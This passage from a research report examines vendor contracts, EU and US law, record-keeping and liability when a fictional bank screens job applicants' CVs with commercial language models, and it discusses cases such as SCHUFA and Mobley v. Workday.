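The limit on liability matters because calls are cheap. At the price Ul Haq and colleagues paid for GPT-6.1 Sol, scoring a CV costs about one cent. A bank that scored 20,000 CVs a year and bought nothing else would pay OpenAI about $200, and could normally recover no more than that if something went wrong. If a rejected applicant sued OpenAI over the screening software, the bank would have to cover OpenAI's costs, because customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the applications they build. The applicant cannot rely on the agreement, because it excludes rights for third parties.

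A bank can also buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic is not responsible for these platforms, and the customer accepts that changes to them may materially affect its use. Anthropic normally has no access to the inputs and outputs there, so the bank would have to ask Amazon or Google for records of how they served a request.

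Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs from some models, which it calls Covered Models, and review them for safety, even if it had promised a customer not to store them. Before telling applicants that "the vendor does not keep your CV", a bank should check whether it uses one of these models.

### Promises outside the contract

The vendors' public documentation contains much of what the bank wants to rely on, such as statements that a dated model name refers to a fixed snapshot and that customers will get a specified amount of notice before the vendor retires a model.

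OpenAI warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", and it defines documentation to include whatever it makes publicly available. The statement about dated snapshots is therefore arguably a contractual promise. OpenAI gives the same warranty in terms approved for US federal agencies in April 2026. The warranty less clearly covers the published notice periods, because it concerns how the services work, and a retirement schedule may only be a policy about them. Customers who learned in October that OpenAI would retire their GPT-4o snapshots after three months, instead of the usual six, could have asked whether the warranty applied. OpenAI can also rewrite its documentation, so the bank should save a dated copy of every page it relies on.

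Anthropic's terms supersede all other understandings and list the documents that make up the entire agreement, including the usage policy, the data processing addendum and the pricing page. The list does not include the model documentation. Anthropic's promise not to update the weights behind an existing model ID is therefore a public statement and does not appear to be a term of the contract. A court might hold Anthropic to it on other grounds, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has broken it, but the bank should record it as a vendor statement rather than a guarantee.

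### Conditions on decisions about people

The standard terms also impose duties on the customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" and decisions on credit, insurance and housing. It requires a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation to review it meaningfully before anyone acts on it, and it requires the customer to tell the person concerned that AI produced it. If the fictional bank used Claude, its process would break the review requirement, because it sends rejection emails to everyone below 70 without someone reviewing those cases first. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 similarly barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review.

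Compliance would also change the applicant's rights. If a recruiter genuinely reviewed the CV that scored 64, the applicant would have to rely less on the GDPR and more on Article 86 of the AI Act.

These conditions can change while a system is running. In an earlier update, Anthropic wrote that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing output, not to business-to-business use. A bank could have concluded that scores seen only by its own staff were exempt. The current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, applies to anyone who uses the model for such recommendations.

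The terms also affect what the bank can tell people about its vendor. Anthropic requires customers to disclose that they used AI, but not which model or whose. OpenAI's agreement prohibits either party from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A letter to one applicant is hardly a public statement, but a notice on the bank's careers page that names OpenAI might be. The bank should get that permission, because an applicant who doesn't know which model scored the CV cannot look up its system card.

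Both vendors prohibit reverse engineering, which may prevent the bank from testing the model as thoroughly as it needs to. Scoring a CV twice with one fact changed is ordinary use, but fitting a surrogate model to thousands of scores is closer to what the terms prohibit. OpenAI's definition of reverse engineering includes attempts to extract the model or discover its underlying algorithms, although a regression that the bank uses only for an audit is very different from a copy of GPT-6. Anthropic's usage policy requires prior authorisation to use outputs to train an AI model, which, read literally, could include a regression. One sentence in the contract permitting audits would settle this and burden the vendor very little.

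### Help that European law requires

A vendor that processes CVs on the bank's behalf needs a data processing contract under Article 28 of the GDPR. The contract must require the vendor to help the bank answer people's requests under the GDPR, "insofar as this is possible", to supply the information that shows it is meeting its duties as a processor, and to allow audits. Both vendors incorporate a data processing addendum into their terms, and OpenAI's current one took effect in January 2026.

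This is probably the bank's strongest existing claim to the vendor's help, because it covers requests for an explanation under Article 15. The vendor could tell the bank which model handled the CV and whether a filter intervened. It could also reply, correctly, that the score cannot be explained. If the bank has given general permission for subcontractors, the vendor must also tell it about new ones and let it object. The bank has no similar right to know when a different model starts handling the CVs.

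Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The bank is most likely the provider of its screening system, and the vendor supplies the model.

Suppliers that make tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duty, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. A company that publishes the weights of a large language model for anyone to download therefore seems to owe its users such an agreement, even though it may not know who they are.

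The article states a purpose but leaves the parties to decide what information serves it. A vendor could offer every customer the same short addendum and claim that this is enough. The vendor's help must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the bank cannot demand an explanation that no current method can produce. The article will apply to hiring systems only from 2 December 2027, because the European Union postponed that part of the Act.

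The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it does not seem to have published any as of November 2026. Until it does, or until the Commission issues the guidelines on Article 25 that the amended Act requires, neither side has an official example of a sufficient agreement.

### What public buyers obtain

Public authorities in the EU can use model clauses for buying AI, drafted by procurement specialists with the Commission's support and updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. In the full version, the supplier agrees to help the authority explain individual results to the people affected, including the key factors behind a result and the input changes that would have led to a different one. Most of the other clauses turn the AI Act's requirements, such as automatic logging and technical documentation,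 into contractual duties.

The clause on explanations covers almost exactly what the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A supplier could run the same tests as the bank to find out which changes to a CV would have raised the score, but it would have to infer the key factors from those tests. The clauses were also written for complete AI systems, so a bank that rents a model through an API would need additional clauses on snapshots and serving software. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, has published sample AI clauses that private companies can adapt in the same way.

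The United States government is among the largest software buyers in the world, so its terms show roughly how far a vendor will go. The terms that OpenAI agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, improve on the standard agreement in several ways:

- No material reduction in the services takes effect without the government's consent.
- Material changes to the agreement need both parties' signatures.
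- Agencies get a refund for unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service they have contracted for.
- They do not have to indemnify OpenAI.

But agencies get the same disclaimer of accuracy and the same annual security report as everyone else. These terms do not entitle an agency to a fixed snapshot of the model, notice of changes in the serving software, or an explanation of an output. The right to refuse a "material reduction" does not help an agency if its model starts scoring people differently without becoming less capable.

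A December 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget lists what federal agencies must obtain when they buy a large language model. They must get at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The bank can already download most of this for free. Agencies can ask for more, such as information about training and evaluations, but the executive order behind the memo discourages them from requiring vendors to disclose model weights.

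### What banks must demand from suppliers

Banks in the EU have more leverage because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, prescribes what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Every contract must cover where the supplier processes data, its help with incidents, its cooperation with supervisors, and the bank's termination rights. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the service as agreed, allow the bank and its supervisors to inspect and audit it, and support an orderly exit.

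A function is critical or important if its disruption would seriously harm the bank's finances or its services to customers. Lending decisions could well qualify, but screening CVs for one analyst's job is very unlikely to. The bank might therefore be able to inspect the vendor over the refused loan, but it could not do so for the job applicant who scored 64. The stronger rules aim to keep services running and secure, so an inspector could find out whether the vendor swapped the model, but DORA does not require anyone to explain a score.

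### Clauses that would fill the gaps

A bank that can negotiate should start by asking for a fixed version. The contract would name the model snapshot and require the vendor to leave its weights and configuration unchanged for, say, two years. The vendor will object that old models take up hardware that newer ones need, and that it must be able to fix a dangerous flaw immediately. The first objection is about price, and OpenAI may already sell dedicated capacity past a model's shutdown date. The second justifies an emergency exception, provided the vendor tells the bank the date of the change.

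With OpenAI, the bank should put this clause in a signed order form, which takes precedence over the other documents and is largely protected from later updates. But OpenAI's *Service terms* state that they control if they conflict with the customer's agreement, so the clause should state that it prevails over them too.

Notice of changes in the serving software is harder to get. Ristea and Mavroudis received 37 configuration codes from OpenAI's steadiest snapshot, so a vendor could fairly reply that constant notices would be useless to customers. It could also say that describing each change to a safety filter would help people evade it. A better clause would require every reply to include separate codes for the weights, the filters and the remaining software, without describing what changed. The bank would ignore most changes in the third code and rescore its 500 test CVs whenever one of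 the first two changed. It could also show later whether two applicants were scored under the same configuration.

To handle disputes, the bank needs access to retired models. A vendor will object that loading an old model for the 40 calls in the counterfactual test on the employment gap costs far more than the calls are worth. But it could run such requests for all its customers together, perhaps once a quarter, and charge for them. Anthropic has already committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. Newer serving software might shift the scores a little, so the bank should rerun the original CV alongside the edited one. An employer in California would want this access for at least the four years it must keep its records.

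The annual audit report could cover more than security at little extra cost. Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The same auditor could check that the weights behind each snapshot stayed the same and that the vendor logged every change to its filters. Vendors may worry about cost and secrecy, but one report would serve every customer, and OpenAI already shares its reports in confidence. The bank could not pass on what it read in confidence, so the clause should allow it to quote the auditor's conclusion to an applicant.

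The bank also needs evidence that a court or regulator can examine, including trade secrets that only the vendor holds. A clause could require the vendor to send the reasoning text, the filter results and the identity of the model directly to the court. The vendor will mainly object that competitors could use its reasoning text to train their own models. Sealed delivery to a court largely addresses this concern, and both vendors' terms already permit disclosures that the law requires.

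Storage is a harder objection to answer, because a vendor would not want to keep the reasoning text of every request, including any personal data, in case one of them led to a lawsuit. Where the API returns an encrypted copy of the text, the bank can store it, and the vendor would only have to keep the key and decrypt the text for the court.

### Who can get these clauses

A customer that spends $200 a year will not get any of these terms. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls companies that build on another company's model the "squeezed middle", because their customers and regulators may demand information that they cannot get from the vendor. It adds that buyers and sellers of AI services negotiate heavily over help with legal compliance, and that contracts often impose detailed duties on developers. This suggests that some customers get concessions, but the article gives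 no figures on how many do or how large a customer has to be to get them.

Smaller banks could negotiate together. In guidance issued in June 2023, the three main US bank regulators mentioned this option for banks with little bargaining power, and also suggested using another supplier or doing the work in-house. Threatening to leave is less effective if the alternative is a worse model. Punzi and colleagues built their recruitment checklist around other companies' models partly because proprietary models outperform open ones in benchmark studies and firms are under pressure to adopt the latest technology. But a bank that only needs to check CVs against five criteria may not need the best model, which would give it more vendors to choose from.

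Even a very large bank can't get an explanation that the vendor doesn't have. Suppose a vendor agreed to "provide the principal reasons for any score on request". To comply, it could edit the CV and rerun the model many times, or it could simply ask the model why it gave the CV a 64. The second method is much less work, so a loosely worded clause would encourage the vendor to use it, and the bank might trust the result more because it came from the vendor.

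If the bank still wants a clause on explanations, it should specify which model snapshot to use, how many times to run it, which facts to change, and that the vendor must deliver all the scores. A bank that can specify this can run the test itself, as long as the snapshot is still available. For the applicant who scored 64, four years of access to the snapshot would therefore be more useful than the vendor's promise to explain.

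## What can a deployer truthfully write down?

Most deployers will get few of these clauses, but they still have to keep records and answer applicants. The fictional bank can draw on its own files, the replies it received through the API, its test results and the vendor's public documentation. Each source supports only some statements, so the bank should know which source a sentence relies on before writing it.

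### Sorting statements by their evidence

| Kind of statement | Example | Evidence to keep | How it goes out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decided by the bank | "We pass on CVs that score 70 or more." | The dated rule, the code that applies it, and the name of the person who approved it | Someone changes the code but not the document |
| Logged by the bank's software | "The model returned 64 on 18 June." | The complete request and reply | It stays true, but the bank may lose it or delete it too early |
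| Measured by the bank | "The CV fell below 70 in 13 of 20 reruns." | Every input and score, with the date, model name, prompt version and number of features tested | The model, the serving software, the prompt or the mix of applicants changes |
| Stated by the vendor | "The vendor states that this name refers to a fixed version." | A dated copy of the page or contract | The vendor edits the page or stops doing what it describes |
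| Unknown | "We do not know what the vendor's filters do." | What the bank asked, when, and what the vendor answered | The vendor discloses more, or researchers find out |

Many ordinary sentences mix what the deployer logged with what the vendor stated. When the bank writes "The same model scored every applicant," it has logged only that every reply carried the same model name. The vendor stated that the name always referred to the same weights. The bank should separate the two claims and attribute the second to the vendor.

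Every "unknown" also needs a reason. The vendor may withhold the information, nobody may know it, or the bank may not have run a test that would reveal it, such as whether applicants' names affect its scores. A bank that blames the "black box" when it has not run such a test hides that it could have found the answer itself.

### The record of the system

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which model version, prompt and settings were live at the time and who approved them. In many organisations, they write, this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. They propose a single chronological record that holds approvals and exceptions alongside technical changes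 and makes tampering detectable. A common method is to give each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that if anyone alters an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match.

The fictional bank should therefore add a dated entry for every change and never overwrite an old one. At the end of October 2026, its record might contain the following. All the details are invented, including the model's name.

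| Entry | Content | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | To choose which applicants for the credit analyst job a recruiter reads | Decided |
| Criteria | A finance degree, experience in credit analysis and clear writing, with an instruction to give more weight to experience than to education | Decided |
| Prompt | Version 3 (full text in the file), in use since 10 June; the head of recruitment approved it | Decided |
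| Model | example-model-2026-03-12, through the vendor's own API | Decided |
| Fixed version | The vendor states that it does not change the weights behind this name; page saved on 8 June | Stated by the vendor |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, one score per CV | Decided |
| Threshold | 70, because the recruiter has time for about 90 of 300 CVs and 30% of the test CVs reached 70 | Decided, using a measurement |
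| Stability test | Of 500 test CVs, 150 passed on 8 June and 165 on 12 October; 27 moved above the threshold and 12 below it. Two June runs had differed on eight CVs. A repeat on 14 October confirmed the rise. | Measured |
| Human review | A recruiter reads every CV that scores 70 or more; nobody reads the others | Decided |
| Known gaps | Effect of names on scores (not tested); effect of the instruction about experience (not tested); the filters and the reasoning text (withheld by the vendor); how the model arrives at a score (nobody knows) | Unknown |

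The bank set the threshold at 70 to fit the time the recruiter had, so a score of 64 does not mean that an applicant is unqualified, and the bank must not tell the applicant that it does.

Some entries could count against the bank. If the model were Claude, the entry on human review would document a breach of Anthropic's usage policy. The lack of a name test could hurt the bank in court, at least in California. According to Mondaq's *California's New AI and Automated Decision Rules*, courts there can consider the quality, scope, recency and results of an employer's bias tests, its response to them, and the lack of any tests. Leaving the missing test out of the record would not help, because the bank would still have no test to produce.

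### The record of one decision

AEPROSER, a Spanish employers' association for outsourcing firms, distinguishes explaining a model from reconstructing a decision. Its *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, defines reconstruction as recovering the links between data, model, decision, human oversight and the person responsible. The bank can reconstruct nearly all of its decision to reject the applicant who scored 64, although it cannot explain the model.

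| Entry | Content | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The original PDF of the CV, and the text that the bank's software extracted from it | Logged |
| Request | The exact text sent, with prompt version 3, the job description and the settings | Logged |
| Model name | Requested and returned: example-model-2026-03-12 | Logged |
| Time | 18 June 2026, 14:07 UTC | Logged |
| Output | 64; the reply ended normally, without a refusal | Logged |
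| Reasoning | An encrypted copy that the bank cannot read | Logged |
| Action | The software compared 64 with 70 and sent a rejection email at 14:10 | Logged |
| Reviewer's action and reasons | None; nobody opened the CV | Logged |
| Added on 2 July | The CV fell below 70 in 13 of 20 reruns, and a copy without the 14-month gap in 4 of 20 | Measured |

The bank needs both the PDF and the extracted text, because the model saw only the text. A recruiter can compare the two to see whether an unusual layout scrambled the dates. The test results need their own date so that nobody later thinks the bank knew about the gap when it rejected the applicant.

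For the applicant who scored 82, the reviewer's entry would record the recruiter's reasons for rejecting the applicant, when the recruiter wrote them, and whether the recruiter could already see the score. The log would prove that the recruiter gave those reasons, but not that they led to the decision.

Roy and colleagues recommend that a screening record separate the evidence, the assessment of each qualification, any authorised exception and the final decision. Suppose a manager approves an interview for an applicant without the required finance degree. If the record contains only "meets the requirements", a later reviewer cannot tell whether the applicant had the degree, the manager waived it, or the model misread the CV.

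### The letter to the applicant

Suppose the applicant wrote to the bank at the end of June to ask why it had rejected the application. The left-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the bank's reply.

| What the bank writes | Kind | What it should not write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We sent your whole CV to a language model run by another company and asked it for a score from 0 to 100 against the job description and our criteria." | Logged | "Our recruitment team carefully assessed your application." Nobody read the CV. |
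| "On 18 June the model returned a score of 64." | Logged | "You did not meet the standard for the job." The score does not establish this. |
| "We pass on only CVs that score 70 or more, so no recruiter read yours." | Decided | "Our process includes human review." It does, but only for other applicants. |
| "We told the model to give more weight to experience than to education. We have not tested whether it does." | Decided; unknown | "The model weighed your experience more heavily than your education." The bank knows only what it asked for. |
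| "On 2 July we scored your CV 20 more times. It got less than 70 in 13 of those runs and 70 or more in seven." | Measured | "We repeated the check and confirmed the result." A third of the runs contradicted it. |
| "We also scored a copy without the 14-month gap between two of your jobs, keeping your years of experience the same. It got less than 70 in four of 20 runs." | Measured | "Gaps in employment play no part in our decisions." The test suggests otherwise. |
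| "The gap therefore made rejection much more likely, but we cannot tell whether it caused your score of 64." | Measured; unknown | "You scored 64 because of the gap." The same CV sometimes passed with the gap in it. |
| "We have not tested the other parts of your CV, and they may have mattered too." | Unknown | "The gap was the only problem." |
| "The model also produced written reasoning, which its vendor does not let us read." | Logged | "The model gave no reasons." |
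| "If you wish, a recruiter will now read your CV, and you can tell us why you think the result is wrong." | Decided | "This decision is final." The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in such cases. |

The bank's lawyers will probably object to the sentences about the gap because they could support a discrimination claim, and might prefer a letter that names only a missing certificate. But the GDPR requires the bank to disclose the principles it actually applied, and the gap is the only one it has evidence for.

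A bank that had run no tests could truthfully send the first four sentences and the last three. Its letter would describe the procedure and offer a review but include nothing about what moved the score. Honest wording alone is therefore not enough, and it may even give banks a reason not to run tests.

### What a compliance checklist expects

In November 2026, Punzi and colleagues published HR-RAI (High Risk – Responsible Artificial Intelligence), a checklist that turns Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, into 94 items. Each item has between one and 22 guiding questions, 488 in total, which developers answer with evidence for the compliance team. The fictional bank, as the likely provider of its screening system, will need such evidence from 2 December 2027.

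Several questions closely match the bank's records. They cover whether it versions its prompts, which settings it chose and why, whether its logs record an outside model's role in each output, and whether those logs include borderline cases, such as a candidate just below a cut-off.

Punzi and colleagues also give examples of the evidence they expect, and mark what becomes available only with an open model.

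| Question, shortened | Evidence with any model | Additional evidence with an open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which features of a candidate do you assume predict performance? | Prompt templates, expert evidence, tests that remove parts of a CV | Analysis of which features matter inside the model |
| How does the system compute its score, and can you see the whole computation? | The vendor's model card, reasons for the chosen measures of quality | The scoring algorithms |
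| Which outputs signal a risk? | Logs, bias checks, automatic alerts | Periodic benchmark tests |
| What helps overseers interpret the output? | Interpretation methods applied to the system's output | Attribution methods applied to the model's internal representations |
| What could go wrong in another company's system? | Version control, fallbacks, monitoring for unusual output | Reports of internal tests that detect deterioration after a model change |

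The last column makes closed models look slightly worse than they are, because only evidence from inside the model requires the weights. The bank's 500-CV test, for example, is a periodic test that works on a closed model.

The bank has to answer the second question by saying that it cannot see the whole computation. The same applies if it is asked whether the information given to users accurately reflects the process that generated the output. HR-RAI is meant to help a provider show that it satisfies every item, and an honest "no" may leave an item unsatisfied. Punzi and colleagues developed the toolkit for an abstract system and have not yet tested it with users, so it is unclear whether any real system built on a closed model could satisfy all 94 items.

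### Keeping records after the model has gone

The bank has to keep different records for different periods, some of them longer than a model's life. The AI Act requires six months for logs, and California requires four years for automated-decision data, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the provider of a high-risk system must keep its EU declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements, available to authorities for ten years. The declaration is of little use without the evidence behind it, so the bank should keep its system record for ten years too.

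Waiting for the AI Act's duties to start would be a mistake. Ben, writing on the blog of the software vendor Grepture, distinguishes paperwork that a company can produce on demand from evidence it has to collect over time. The bank can write a description of its criteria in 2027, but it can't recover a request from 2026 that it didn't save.

Even if the bank stores the request and reply, it can't run new tests on them once the vendor retires the model, which may happen within a year or so. It could run the tests in advance. The bank rejects about 210 of 300 applicants. It could score each rejected CV and five edited versions 20 times each, with the edits changing the name, the address, an employment gap, the degree and the length of experience. That makes 210 × 6 × 20 = 25,200 calls, which would cost about $250 at roughly one cent each. Preparing the 1,050 edited CVs would cost far more in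 staff time, so the bank could test only borderline CVs and those with open complaints, and finish before the retirement date.

Stored test results cover only what somebody thought to test. If an applicant claims three years later that the model penalised a foreign university, and the bank never tested for this, nobody outside the vendor can settle the claim. The bank can run the old CV through the successor model, but it must label the result as a measurement of the successor. It should also keep the encrypted reasoning in case a court can get the vendor to decrypt it.

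However, the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A reasonable compromise is to keep a rejected applicant's CV until both the period for legal claims and the legal retention period have ended. The bank could then delete the CV and keep only the anonymous test results. If it deleted CVs after six months but kept the scores for four years, nobody could re-examine the decisions once the CVs were gone.

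### Giving the model less to decide

The bank could also change the process so that there is less to explain. The model would only extract facts from the CV, and the bank's software would turn them into a score by a written rule, for example:

*s* = 40*d* + min(*m*, 36) + 24*q*

Here *d* is 1 if the applicant has a finance degree and 0 otherwise, *m* is the number of months spent in credit analysis, and *q* is 1 if the applicant holds a professional certificate and 0 otherwise. If the model finds a degree, 24 months of experience and no certificate, the score is 40 + 24 + 0 = 64.

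The bank could now tell the applicant exactly how it arrived at 64, and that six more months of experience or a certificate would have been enough. A gap in employment would not lower the score, because the rule has no deduction for one. The bank could also examine the rule before using it and notice that nobody without a finance degree can score more than 60, which makes the degree a requirement. It would then have to defend that requirement, which it might never have noticed if the model had produced only a single score.

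Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar division of labour on medical bills in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*. Ordinary software checked fixed rules, such as how often a doctor may charge for a treatment. The model judged only whether the medical notes supported each item, contradicted it or lacked required information. When it judged that the notes supported or contradicted an item, it had to quote them word for word. If the quotation was missing or invalid, the software marked the judgment as incomplete and would not approve the bill. The team used 36 invented cases to compare this design with one in which the model did everything in a single request.

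| Model | Correct, divided task | Correct, single request | Wrongly approved, divided task | Wrongly approved, single request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma4:31b | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Two models did better with the divided task and two did worse, so the bank should expect decisions it can inspect, but not better ones. The experiment was small, with one run per model, and the models were far weaker than the best commercial ones. The quotation rule also overturned 21 judgments, 19 of which had been correct. In a hiring process, a recruiter would have to read those CVs.

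The software did prevent one kind of contradiction. In a single request, qwen3:14b identified a code on the bill with no applicable rule, then approved the bill anyway. In the divided version, the final result followed from the recorded findings.

How the model reads the document remains opaque. Roy and colleagues asked four models to mark each qualification in a CV as present, absent or unclear. When the researchers removed required qualifications, the models' detection rates ranged from 26% to 87%. In the bank's process, such errors would give some applicants points they had not earned and push others down the recruiter's queue.

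Quotations catch only some of these errors because the software checks that the quoted words occur in the document, not that they support the judgment. Hölter and colleagues note that even a single matching letter can pass. *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes an AI system for reviewing scientific papers, reports a similar problem. The system's log entries supported 98.3% of the sampled review points, but only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the paper under review. Misread tables were one of the main causes, and many CVs put dates in columns or tables. The bank should therefore check a sample of extracted facts against the CVs.

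Vague criteria also leave decisions with the model. If the rule awards points for "credit analysis", the model still has to decide whether a year in loan administration counts. Hölter and colleagues found that all four models identified more missing information when the criteria spelled out what the notes had to contain. gemma4:31b went from identifying seven of 14 missing items to identifying 13. The bank could define credit analysis in the prompt, but no definition can cover every career, so an applicant with unusual but relevant experience may lose points that a good recruiter would have given.

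The bank could instead train its own small classifier. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) argues that such models suit regulated decisions better, partly because established tools can estimate how much each word contributed to a result. However, the bank would have to train on past hiring decisions, and the classifier could reproduce their biases.

Extracted facts can also be checked when a dispute comes late. If the bank recorded 24 months and the applicant says 30, a recruiter can open the stored CV and count, even if the vendor retired the model years ago. If the applicant is right, the bank can correct the score to 70 and pass the CV on, though nobody may ever learn why the model miscounted.

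## Who should be responsible for the explanation?

In its letter to the applicant who scored 64, the bank admits several gaps in its knowledge. The vendor could fill some of them, but nobody can fill the others yet. Regulators, judges and researchers disagree about who should have to answer for these gaps. Some would hold the deployer responsible, some the vendor, and some would divide the duty between the two. Others would keep opaque models out of such decisions, or think an applicant needs a good appeal more than an explanation. The choice affects this applicant because whoever has to answer may not know the reason, may be unable to change the result, or may find it cheaper not to investigate.

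### The deployer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, puts the duty on the buyer. Under its guidance *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, an organisation that gets its AI system from a supplier has, as data controller, "the primary responsibility" for ensuring that the system can produce an appropriate explanation. The buyer should get enough training and support from the supplier for its staff to understand the model. If an off-the-shelf system offers no explanations of its own, the buyer may need a second model alongside it to provide them. In July 2026 the guidance was marked as under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, so its details may change.

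There are good reasons to start with the deployer. The applicant has dealt only with the bank and may not know the vendor exists. The bank chose to use a model, wrote the criteria and set the threshold, so it made most of the choices an applicant could contest. It is also the only party that can promptly give the CV to a recruiter. The bank saves the expense of having staff read about 210 CVs, and it could run the 40 calls that revealed the effect of the employment gap for about 40 cents. Having to explain its decisions would also give it a reason to choose a model it can test.

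The deployer may not have the explanation. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, which a federal court in Texas considered in 2017, a school district scored teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved. It bought the scores from the software company SAS, which kept its method secret, and aimed to remove most of the teachers with the lowest scores. The district did not check the scores, and the teachers could not recalculate them. Correcting the data for one teacher would have meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's score.

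The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and let their due process claim against the district go to trial. The judge also wrote that the proper remedy in such a case is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

So a deployer can answer for a score it does not understand, because it can always stop using the score. The teachers got protection from the score but did not learn how SAS had arrived at it. The fictional bank also has less to fear than the school district did, because the constitutional right to due process binds public bodies, and in Houston it protected jobs that the teachers already held.

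The second model the ICO suggests is of limited help, because a surrogate like the one for the freelance marketplace is too imprecise for borderline CVs and could easily give this applicant the wrong reason. The duty also discourages testing if it covers only what the bank already knows, because a bank that runs no tests has nothing awkward to disclose. The ICO partly addresses this by expecting organisations to produce their documentation and tests in an audit.

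### The vendor

The vendor holds the model as well as the filter results and the hidden reasoning, so only the vendor can examine the model's internal numbers or run a retired snapshot. It can also spread the cost of a study over thousands of customers, who would otherwise each have to repeat the work. A customer that spends $200 a year cannot bargain for any of this, so the vendor will probably provide it only if the law requires it.

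The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted part of this argument in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

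According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with the person. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe the person no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

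The bank's applicant faces a similar gap, but the judgment fits the bank's vendor less well. SCHUFA designed its own scoring method, held its own data about people and sold the result as an assessment of them. The bank's vendor receives a CV and the bank's criteria, returns a number and keeps no file on the applicant. Such a vendor will often be a processor acting on the bank's instructions, and the GDPR requires controllers, not processors, to provide the explanation. A company that sold ready-made scores of job applicants from its own database would be much closer to SCHUFA.

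The judgment may help the applicant who scored 82 and whom the recruiter rejected. If the recruiter drew strongly on the score, the score could count as an automated decision even though a person made the final choice. The bank could not avoid the GDPR's rules by having a recruiter approve whatever the model recommends.

But the vendor cannot explain this score of 64 either, and it does not know whether the bank's criteria suit the job. To answer applicants directly, it would have to identify them and keep their CVs, which many banks would not want. If it were made responsible, it might also raise its prices or prohibit the use of its models in hiring, which would protect applicants only if whatever the bank used instead were better.

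### Workday and the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit, is testing whether a software vendor can be liable for how employers screen applicants with its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform from 2017 on and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination.

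Workday replied that a software vendor is not an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). American discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person then performs it.

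At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about a vendor that deliberately sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed against an employer only if the employer knew about the rejections. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be, and companies could escape liability by handing their hiring decisions to software.

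She also described vendors who would not be agents. If an employer sorts its workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and excludes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. The same goes for an email provider that delivers a rejection. Mobley's complaint, by contrast, described software that did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

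The fictional bank's vendor falls between Workday and the spreadsheet company. The bank wrote the criteria and the threshold, as an employer with a spreadsheet would, but the model assesses how well a CV meets those criteria, which a spreadsheet does not do. The vendor could reply that it sells a general-purpose model and that the bank alone turned it into a hiring tool. If the vendor is Anthropic, it could add that its terms require a person to review such recommendations. Mobley's case will not settle this question, because Workday sells its product for recruitment.

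Since then, Lin has allowed further claims under California law. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too, but Lin rejected this in June 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that a business acting for an employer can be directly liable for discrimination (Justia, *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

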